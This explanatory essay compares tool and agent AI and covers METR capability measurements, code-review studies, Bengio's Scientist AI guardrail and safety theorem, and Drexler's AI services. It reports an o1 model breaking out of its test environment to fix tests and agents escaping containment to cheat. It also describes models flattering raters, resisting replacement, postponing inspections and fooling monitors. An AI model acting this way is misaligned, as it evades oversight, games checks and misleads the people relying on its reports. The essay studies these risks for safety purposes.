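Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It learned to predict moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Self-play exposed it to positions that did not occur in the human games. Programs trained only on human games can respond badly to moves so poor that no person would try them.

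Another of his examples, YouTube's recommendation system, is less reassuring. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that earn reward. In a 2019 talk, a developer called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the system could "lead the users toward a different state". The improvement came from selecting recommendations for their effect on viewers, which is also how a tool with goals could come to manipulate the people it advises.

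However, most of the actions on Gwern's list happen inside the computer. A network that chooses which part of an image to examine gains no money, machinery or internet access, and a person still decides what to do with its answer. Developers could allow all of these internal choices and keep Karnofsky's display step. Even a predictor without goals might use search and software. Modern language models also get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, without running experiments.

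A person can also approve experiments in the outside world. The system could propose the next dose and a chemist could run the test. If she takes a day to approve each one, ten tests take ten days longer. Because keeping her involved causes delay, the intelligence argument for experiments is largely the economic one again. It applies fully only where learning needs far more trials than people could approve, as when a robot arm learns to grip by making thousands of attempts.

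Developers may also give a system more agency than they intend. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and mentions that OpenAI's o1 model once broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. One incident can't establish a general tendency, but this one suggests that intending to build a tool isn't enough to keep a system's choices internal.

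### Whether an agent can always act as a tool

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is never less capable than the best tool. An agent can behave as a tool by choosing only to communicate, so every behaviour open to a tool is also open to an agent. The best agent can therefore perform at least as well as the best tool, and can perform better where taking action helps.

Gwern attaches two conditions to the proof that an ideal agent can match a tool. The agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. The proof also compares the best behaviour available to each system, but training may not find that behaviour, and an agent's larger set of possible behaviours is harder to search. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to implement and can need much more computation to train. A company with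 a fixed budget might therefore get better predictions from a tool.

The proof does not show that the agent is as safe as the tool. The same reasoning shows that the worst agent is at least as dangerous as the worst tool, because A contains every behaviour in T and more. The best-scoring agent would be a safe choice if V counted every possible harm, but developers can train only on what they can measure.

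Suppose a ministry scores plans by how soon a treatment is ready. With a tool, the best plan takes 90 days because officials must approve every step. An agent could follow that plan too, but it could also finish in 60 days by ordering supplies itself, or in 40 by testing on patients without their consent. Training that rewards speed favours the 40-day plan. A tool can't carry out that plan but an agent can, so an agent that behaves like a tool is safe only as long as it keeps choosing to.

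### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of how much work AI can do alone come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a human expert. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each AI system's chance of success as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the leading systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that it may have doubled every four months in 2024.

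By 2026, AI systems were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated its results for 14 models, most of which stayed within the earlier margins of error. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task a system can manage, though people often mistake it for how long the system can work unattended. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a system can do everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people timed on them knew about as little of each project as a new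 employee would. Systems do worse on messier tasks, and their results fall substantially when someone judges the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks.

Reliability matters even more to a manager deciding whether to stop reviewing a system's work. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, but not for 99%, which would require many more tasks, all of them very short. A manager therefore can't use the chart to find the task length at which an unreviewed system would fail one time in a hundred.

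Equal steps along the chart also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A short doubling time may partly reflect the range of task lengths over which it was measured.

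*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, reports new measurements of AI abilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the new measurements added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but judgment lagged behind coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reviewers supply this kind of judgment, so AI's strength in coding does not yet let a company do without them.

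In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google that AI completes far shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart predict, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. Work inside a company is a better guide to the value of autonomy than an automatically scored test, though his evidence comes from two firms that chose what to publish.

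### More code, less review

Software companies have already reached the limit of human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that are accepted into a program) per engineer. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, based on its own labels.

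Developers were then opening 2.09 times as many pull requests each as in early 2025. The main estimate of AI's own contribution is lower, at 1.46 times, because it compares developers with colleagues in the same months, which removes changes that affected everyone. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

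The company coped mostly by shifting review to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. With 3.1 times the volume, those figures imply roughly nine times as many changes went through without human review. People commented on about 21% of changes, down from 39%. Late in the period, the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

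This is the drift from tool to agent that Karnofsky thought possible. It happened because there was more code than people could read, without any announced decision to trust AI more. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, but He and colleagues note that this measure of quality misses many defects and maintenance problems. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with generous AI budgets and many new projects, so the productivity gain is closer to an upper bound than to an average.

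AI tools can increase the amount of code developers write much more than the number of releases they make. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. With all generations of AI tools in use, the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them.

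Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For example, a stage that gives both inputs equal weight produces ((X⁻³ + H⁻³)/2)^(−1/3), where X is AI's output and H is human effort. If both start at 1 and H stays the same, production can rise by at most 26%, however much X grows.

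A manager could read this as a reason to remove the people, as Gwern would predict, but removing them helps only if AI can do their work. If they were deciding which features customers need, removing them would increase the number of releases without making the software more useful. Use of new apps has stayed flat, which is consistent with this, though customers may need more time to discover them.

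Formal review is also not always what holds work back. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used a natural experiment from June 2026, when a US export control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Among the 297 of them Hua followed, the share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, a difference within the margin of error.

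That share was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Many public projects therefore already work with almost no outside review, and a better model still didn't noticeably increase the amount of finished work.

### AI research at Anthropic

More autonomy might matter most in AI research, because each improvement could help to build the next system. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark had grown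 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to make self-reported productivity a poor guide to results.

The measured acceleration is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

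People still directed the research, and much of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is evidence that AI can be very valuable without running the whole process. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, and found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress.

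### Narrow tools and changed incentives

AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, is a strong counterexample to the intelligence argument because it reached the front of its field without choosing any experiments. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and scientists decide what to do with the prediction. Its developers trained it mainly on structures that laboratories had already worked out. DeepMind and its partners have published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

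The problem AlphaFold solved had advantages that most problems lack. Biologists had spent decades collecting solved examples, and each protein shape gave the developers a fairly clear answer to check against. A ministry planning its response to an epidemic has neither. AlphaFold is also weaker evidence against the economic argument, because it shows that a tool can be enormously valuable, whereas Gwern claims that an agent will usually be worth more. A drug company might well earn more by connecting AlphaFold to an agent that designs compounds and runs the tests. Gwern's reading list includes a more direct challenge, Eric Drexler's argument that narrow systems will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

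Liability and regulation can counter the economic incentive to give AI systems more autonomy by making it less profitable. Suppose dropping human review saves a company $2 million a year but creates a 1% annual chance of an accident that does $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would keep its reviewers. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 million, its expected cost is $0.5 million a year, and dropping the review makes it $1.5 million a year better off. A liability rule therefore keeps people involved only if the company can pay for the damage or has to insure against it.

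Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain. A law can't change how well an agent learns, so the intelligence argument still holds. Developers could respond by training an agent in simulation and selling only its advice. Armed forces are harder to restrain, since a government can exempt them from its own rules and they fear falling behind a rival. Gwern notes that the US military had long insisted it would never use fully autonomous drones, but that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

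## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no goals

Gwern expects developers to turn tools into agents deliberately, because agents are worth more. Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer deep learning, thinks developers also create agents by accident, because the usual training gives language models goals that nobody requested. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop a different kind of training. Its planned system, Scientist AI, estimates how likely statements are to be true, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. If the method works, it will produce the kind of tool Karnofsky had assumed, one that is very capable but has no goals.

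### How training can create unrequested goals

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to imitate a huge amount of human writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems with checkable answers, completing tasks with software, and giving answers that human raters like. Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that both stages can give the model goals.

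Imitation can do so because the people who wrote the text had goals, such as winning arguments, keeping their jobs and staying alive. A model that predicts their writing well has to reproduce the patterns those goals left in it. Suppose a model that handles an office's email reads that a newer system will replace it. People in stories often fight back in that position, so the model might send an email to stop the replacement just because that is a plausible way to continue the story.

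Rewarding approval can also teach a model to flatter. Suppose an official asks whether her school closures slowed the virus, and the evidence suggests that they did little. The model could tell her so, or it could credit her with saving thousands of lives. If raters prefer the flattering answer six times out of ten, training makes flattery more likely, even though nobody set it as a goal. The reward depends on how an answer affects the rater, and Bengio points out that raters can be flattered, deceived or kept uninformed. A larger model trained for longer is better at finding answers that win approval in these ways.

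*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the result learned implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify and may be unable to detect in the system's answers.

Flattery is the best-supported example, because most users have seen it and the reward for approval explains it directly. Attempts to avoid shutdown are harder to explain, since a model could copy them from human writing or learn that staying in operation helps it earn rewards. In 2025, TIME reported that nearly all known cases of models cheating or evading shutdown came from contrived experiments. By September 2026, Bengio could cite agents that had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had launched cyberattacks. He presents his explanations of these incidents as hypotheses. A better test would compare an ordinary language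 model with a copy retrained by LawZero's method, and the 2026 paper suggests an experiment of this kind.

### Separating claims from facts

Before training, an automatic process in LawZero's design rewrites every piece of text as a statement that is either true or false. Bengio and colleagues call this epistemic contextualisation. The process states direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems as facts, and records almost everything else as a claim, with its source and date. For example, it would record only that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Whether the Earth does so is a separate question, with its own probability.

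The predictor treats a claim as evidence and has to work out how strong it is. Suppose a company announces that its compound stops the new virus. Before the announcement, the predictor gave the compound a 5% chance of working. Companies announce success 90% of the time when a compound works and 30% of the time when it does not. The probability that the compound works rises to (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 14%. Three independent announcements would raise it to about 59%. If two of the three copied the other, it should stay at 14%, so the predictor needs to know where each claim came from. A model that imitates text could repeat the announcement because it had read it so often.

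This calculation is Bayesian updating, which revises a starting probability in the light of evidence. P₀ is the prior, the set of probabilities that the system starts with, and Dₙ is the dataset of n records. Pₙ(y | x) is the posterior, the probability that statement y is true given context x and all of Dₙ. The predictor, Q, estimates this posterior as Q(y | x). Nobody can calculate Pₙ exactly because there are far too many possible explanations of the data. Training instead reduces a measure of error, J(Q), which is zero only if Q matches Pₙ on every question.

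Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the model, and never on the effects those answers might have. An honest predictor can still be wrong. In the example, it would give the compound a 14% chance of working even if the compound did work.

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but give no algorithm for it. The sorting rule can be hard to apply. For example, a hospital's published spreadsheet of patients' temperatures might count as a set of measurements or as a claim by the hospital. If the process treats it as measurements and somebody invented the numbers, the predictor will take false data as certain. But if it treats everything doubtful as a claim, the predictor will have few facts to learn from outside mathematics and laboratory science. They prefer this second, more cautious approach, and expect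 rare sorting errors to make the system less certain or less willing to answer. They also acknowledge that an attacker might corrupt the sorting process.

### The Explainer

A neural network can answer a question in one quick calculation, which Bengio and colleagues compare to intuition. For harder questions, they add a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might account for the answer. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement and of the answer given that statement, then averages the results.

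Suppose a ministry asks whether a compound will help patients with a viral infection, and the Explainer proposes that it blocks an enzyme the virus needs. The predictor gives this statement a 30% chance of being true. It estimates a 60% chance that the compound helps patients if it blocks the enzyme, and a 2% chance if it does not. The overall chance that the compound helps is therefore 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 19%. In practice the system would average over several sets of proposed statements. Chemists can inspect the reasoning and test the claim about the enzyme, which they could not do with the 19% figure alone.

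Whenever a source claims X, the Explainer must also include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the claim. The predictor therefore learns to estimate whether X is true, even in subjects where the data contain only claims. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to become central to the Explainer's explanations, because a single fact can explain why thousands of people in different places say the same thing.

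But "X is true" might come to mean something slightly different inside the model. If the ministry asks whether a drug is safe, the predictor might instead answer whether a regulator would call it safe. The two answers match in nearly all past records. They differ when regulators were wrong and nobody found out, and in those cases the data cannot correct the model. Researchers call the general problem of getting a model's answers to reflect its internal beliefs "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves it. They argue that a false meaning would fit badly with paraphrases, measurements and related statements, and suggest testing the predictor with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim.

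### Training that ignores consequences

The central safety requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that developers must not reward the predictor, adjust it or choose between versions of it based on the effects of its answers. They may still train it to forecast what would happen if it gave a certain answer. A predictor trained this way has no incentive to bring about one outcome rather than another, which is why the paper's title calls it disinterested.

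This rule excludes reinforcement learning on human approval. It also prevents a company from releasing two versions and keeping the one that makes better forecasts in use, because self-fulfilling forecasts can also improve a version's record. Nor can the company use results from deployment to decide which predictor to train next, though it may include them as ordinary evidence in a larger dataset for a later training run. A business would find the rule hard to keep, since it normally drops products that customers dislike.

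The formal definition uses symmetries, which are ways of swapping possible futures that are equally likely under the prior without changing the past. Training is consequence-invariant if no such swap changes how it updates the predictor. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a point that moves one step left or right at a time, where the forecast itself affects the chance of each direction. Left and right are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them alike. It cannot steer the point to +5 from every starting position, because that would favour the right, but it could still steer the point to 0, which is its own mirror image. The definition therefore rules out only some kinds of steering, and how much it protects depends on how many such symmetries the real world has.

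Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, so more than one could prove correct if published. In that case, the paper leaves the choice to ordinary program code outside the predictor, which follows a written rule, such as picking the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm.

### The guardrail

Bengio and colleagues use "scaffold" to mean the code that sends questions to the predictor and decides what to do with its answers. The scaffold runs a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would make a specified harm more likely.

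Designers first describe a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. For each proposed answer q, the predictor estimates the chance of H if the system releases q and if it withholds q. The guardrail compares the log-odds of these two probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p, written logit(p), is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The increase in risk is

Δ = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, withhold q),

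where c is the context, including the question and possibly earlier answers. If Δ is negative, it counts as zero. The system withholds the answer when Δ is at least α, a threshold that the designers choose.

Suppose a user asks how to make a compound, and H is a mass poisoning. The predictor estimates the probability of H as 0.001 if the system withholds the answer and 0.004 if it releases it. The log-odds are about −6.91 and −5.52, so Δ is about 1.39. The system would withhold the answer at a threshold of 1 but release it at 1.5.

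A threshold of 1 blocks any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more, however small the initial risk. It would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from one in a million to four in a million, but release one that raised it from 30% to 50%, because Δ is then only about 0.85. Designers would probably want a limit on the absolute risk as well.

The rule also assesses each answer separately. If each of 100 answers adds 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, all of them pass. If the increases add up, the total of 10 raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 96%. The safety argument therefore needs a limit on the total risk over the whole period of use. Bengio and colleagues call this limit A_safe and compare it with a_H(Q), the total increase in the log-odds of harm H from using predictor Q behind its guardrail instead of never answering. They require even the ideal predictor,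 Pₙ, to stay within the limit (a_H(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe). The guardrail does not ensure this, so designers must check or assume it for each harm and each use.

The rule also assumes that saying nothing is the safe choice. In an epidemic, withholding a treatment could lead to deaths, and the paper says such cases need a separate analysis.

### The safety theorem

A perfect predictor would match Pₙ, but real training stops before that point, so the predictor could have errors that make it dangerous. Bengio and colleagues define a predictor as dangerous when a_H(Q) > A_safe. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces such a predictor.

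The theorem first groups randomly initialised predictors, those that exist before training, by how much error they have. It finds the group with the largest share of dangerous predictors. The chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor is then at most this share multiplied by the greatest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within any group. In symbols,

νₜ{Q is dangerous} ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

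Here νₜ is the probability distribution over the predictors that training might have produced by step t. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any narrow band of error J(Q). C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share in any band. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is a trillion, the limit is 1, which holds for any probability.

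The proof is short. In every band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times the share before it, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The average over all bands therefore has the same limit. The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite and that training cannot reach any set of predictors that had zero probability at the start. Showing that C_bad × R_shell is small is the difficult part.

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the danger of 20 separate answers, and a random predictor has a 10% chance of making each error. If the errors are independent, the chance of making all 20 is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. This calculation is only an illustration. It proves nothing about a real predictor, and the theorem does not assume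 independence. The paper gives a similar illustration with 10,000 errors and the same warning.

Correlated errors can make this calculation badly wrong. Suppose 1% of predictors share a mistaken belief about how a toxin spreads, and this makes each of the 20 errors 90% likely. The other 99% make each error about 9.2% of the time, so the average is still 10%. The chance of making all 20 errors is then about 0.01 × 0.9²⁰, or roughly one in 800. Testing the errors one at a time would not reveal the correlation. Correlations like this seem likely in a neural network, because a single false belief can affect every answer that depends on it.

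An appendix to the paper gives a geometric argument that dangerous predictors are rare. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and only 10 matter for a certain harm. An arrow pointing in a random direction will have, on average, 1% of its squared length in those 10. By the appendix's formula, the chance that it has 10% or more is below 10⁻³¹. But Bengio and colleagues accept that the errors may not point in random directions. If the harmful errors lie in directions that J barely penalises, dangerous predictors may be much more common.

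They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal towards harm. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if they share some other feature that it rewards. Researchers can look for evidence of this by, for instance, searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar amounts of error. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the search could not prove the claim. In practice, nobody can compute C_bad or R_shell directly.

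Another appendix gives a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, Q approaches Pₙ, so its risk approaches that of the ideal predictor. This supports the claim in Bengio and colleagues' original 2025 proposal that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer. However, the argument describes what happens in the limit and does not show how much computing power would be enough.

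### Harms outside the theorem

The theorem covers harm that comes from the predictor's own hidden goals or coordinated errors, but not misuse. Bengio told Wiblin that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. He now thinks people are probably more likely to use AI to seize power than to lose control of it unintentionally, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent that loss of control.

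The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or hazards that don't show up in the data. The definition of a dangerous predictor uses Pₙ, the best estimate from the available evidence, instead of the truth. Suppose a new drug causes cancer after ten years and no existing evidence suggests it. Pₙ gives the cancer a low probability, so a predictor that recommends the drug counts as safe. The argument also excludes cases where a single mistaken answer is enough to cause a catastrophe, because its case that dangerous predictors are rare depends on harms that require many errors or very large ones.

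Bengio and colleagues also do not cover questions designed to fool the predictor, data chosen to produce harmful answers, or interactions between several predictors, all of which matter for practical use. In its public statement about the paper, LawZero (2026) acknowledged many of the limits but claimed that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. A lower guardrail threshold makes the system less useful because it withholds more answers, though it does not make the predictor less accurate.

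### Tests, cost and criticism

The 2026 paper contains no experiments and leaves its main practical assumptions to future work, including that the predictor will understand factual statements as people intend them. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported that Bengio had gone from despair three years earlier to confidence that developers can build AI without hidden goals. He told Wiblin that his optimism came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work.

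According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero planned to start from open-source models, demonstrate the method, and then ask donors, governments or AI companies to fund training at full scale. The safety argument requires a predictor trained only on contextualised data. Open-source models have already learned from ordinary human text, so the argument does not apply to them even after retraining. A successful prototype could therefore show that the method makes a model more honest, but not that the full guarantee holds.

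LawZero would need far more money than it has raised to build the full system. TIME reported that it had raised nearly $30 million by its launch. *How to keep AI in check?*, in the Canadian magazine Be Giant, gives $40 million, which may be the same sum in Canadian dollars. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026, hoped to raise hundreds of millions with government support, and would need billions to train a model as large as the leading ones. Bengio argues that his method can reuse most of the data and techniques behind today's models and need not cost more than they do. But he told The Guardian, as TRT World reported, that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero therefore cannot rely on a small, cheap predictor to supervise the most capable agents.

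Wiblin doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable than current models, because companies would be investing in it if it were. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods. His first explanation weakened in July 2026, when the paper appeared. Wiblin also reports critics' objections that the approach would be less solid in practice than in theory and could arrive too late to matter.

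A more basic objection is that training for accuracy might itself produce an agent. In a discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one contributor argued that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist (goal-directed) system, because such systems are general and generality helps with prediction. Another had pointed out that developers normally fit a predictor to past observations and extrapolate from them, which doesn't require a confined agent.

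The objection suggests one way C_bad could be large, although it was not made about LawZero's theorem. If planning helps a model to predict, then training for accuracy may favour models that plan, even though training never rewards them for influencing anyone. Some of those models might use their planning to influence people after training. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would have to show up in the Explainer's statements or make coordinated errors, which J would penalise. That penalty could be very small if the planner made its errors only in situations that training seldom covered. For this reason, the paper requires a minimum share of training questions to be about harm.

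### Whether the whole system becomes an agent

LawZero says that "separate, auditable code" can carry out any actions the system needs to take, such as searching or using other software. But that code could also turn the whole system into an agent by running Karnofsky's program with the instruction to act restored. It would use the predictor to score possible actions and the guardrail to discard some of them, then act, record the result and start again.

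Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be agentic even if the predictor is not, and they leave the safety of such systems to later work. Bengio told Wiblin that he wants to build an agent of this kind because companies are demanding agents. He believes a modified version of the same training would give it similar guarantees.

Separate code has the advantage that Bostrom saw in an explicit agent structure, since people can read and change the goal and the risk threshold. The predictor also has no goals that would lead it to mislead them about what an action will do. But people cannot tell from the code which plan the system will choose, just as they cannot tell a chess program's next move by reading the program. The predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder to carry out a long plan, but the code keeps a record of earlier results that gives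 the whole system a memory.

Instrumental convergence can then arise again from the code. Suppose the goal is to deliver a treatment within 60 days. The predictor honestly estimates an 80% chance of success if the system stops for a scheduled inspection and an 85% chance if it postpones the inspection. Although the predictor has no goal of avoiding inspection, the code will postpone it unless the designers included avoiding inspection in their description of harm.

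Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say their argument does not need a perfect definition, because the definition affects only the guardrail and their analysis, not the predictor's training. That is a reasonable answer for a system that only answers questions. But an agent that searches for the most effective action puts the definition under optimisation pressure, because any harmful action the guardrail fails to recognise remains available and may score highest.

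LawZero's nearest goal is to use the predictor to supervise another company's agent, which requires only a forecast of whether each proposed action would cause harm. This raises a similar problem, because a capable agent with its own goals could look for descriptions of its actions that the predictor misjudges, and the safety argument doesn't cover questions designed to fool the predictor. The design might help, because it treats text from the agent as a claim instead of an instruction. If the agent writes that an action is harmless, the predictor records only that the agent said so. It must then judge the action from other evidence, some of which the agent may also control.

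## General capability from many limited services

LawZero hopes to remove a model's goals by changing how developers train it. Eric Drexler instead questioned whether general capability requires a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed comprehensive AI services, a large collection of task-limited systems that together could do whatever a general agent could.

A service delivers, in Drexler's words, "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". It has a task, a budget and a stopping point. His main example is translation. A system that translates chemistry textbooks well needs knowledge of chemistry, and might one day have more of it than any person. But its task is only to translate the text it is given, and it stops when the translation is finished.

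Drexler's answer to instrumental convergence relies on the limits placed on each service. Survival and extra resources are useful to an agent whose goal stretches into the future. But suppose a service has ten minutes to predict whether a compound is toxic, and its developers score it on accuracy and on how little computing time it uses. Spending time acquiring more computers would lower its score, so stronger optimisation should make it concentrate harder on the task. Drexler expected the organisations that use such services to keep pursuing money and influence, and he thought AI agents that used them might do so too. He considered the question of what AI systems might choose to do relatively tractable, but this leaves open how people might choose to use them.

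### A drug project divided into services

The health ministry from the epidemic example could develop its treatment with four services.

| Service | What it receives | What it returns | How people or rival services check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | The virus's genome, published studies and a two-hour limit | Ten proteins that a drug might block, with the evidence for each | A rival service looks for contrary studies, and a biologist chooses one protein |
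| Design | The structure of that protein and a fixed amount of computing time | 200 compounds, ranked by how well they should block it | A rival service ranks the same compounds, and chemists make and test the best 20 |
| Toxicity | The structures of those 20 compounds, without their ranks | The likely harm from each, with a measure of confidence | Laboratory staff test the compounds on cells, and a toxicologist examines any disagreement |
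| Trial planning | Laboratory results for the two best compounds, and the legal rules | Doses, patient numbers and conditions for stopping the trial | A statistician reviews the plan, and the regulator approves or refuses it |

None of these services needs the goal of ending the epidemic, because the ministry supplies it by deciding what to ask for next. Drexler argued that developers can constrain a system by restricting the information and resources that reach it, so nobody needs to understand how each service works internally. The toxicity service can't favour the design service's first choice because it isn't told which compound that was. It also can't book a laboratory or contact a patient.

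However, restricting information makes mistakes harder to catch, so someone still has to understand the whole project. If the biologist chooses the wrong protein, the later services may work perfectly on a useless problem, and none of them receives the studies that would reveal the mistake.

### Services that develop services

Four services can do only four kinds of task. Suppose the ministry discovers that the drug must reach deep lung tissue, but no existing service can predict whether it will. In Drexler's scheme, other services would interpret the ministry's request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, and then build and test a new predictor. The collection is general because it can keep adding services in this way.

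The ministry would receive a fixed version of the predictor, which it could test before relying on it. Drexler stressed that a system doesn't have to keep learning to be competent. He compared a fixed system to a scientist who has lost the ability to form long-term memories but can still solve hard problems.

AI research also consists of tasks, such as designing chips, benchmarks and training methods, so services could automate it piece by piece. Each improvement would help build the next. Drexler thought such services would be easier to build than the single self-rewriting machine that earlier writers had usually pictured, and at least as useful. In *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the scheme with Drexler, noted a parallel with nanotechnology, where Drexler had advocated precise manufacturing over machines that copy themselves.

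Another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, doubted that separating learning from use gives much protection. A system can still learn after training, for example by reading and keeping notes. If it planned to seize power, it could study the relevant textbooks and wait until it was confident of success, without having to practise and fail where people could see.

### The open agency model

By 2023, language models could write plans for almost anything, and Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, described how to use them without giving one agent the whole job. In his scheme, some models propose various plans in response to a request, and others evaluate them. People use the evaluations to choose a plan. Task-specific agents then carry it out in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors check whether the plan needs revising.

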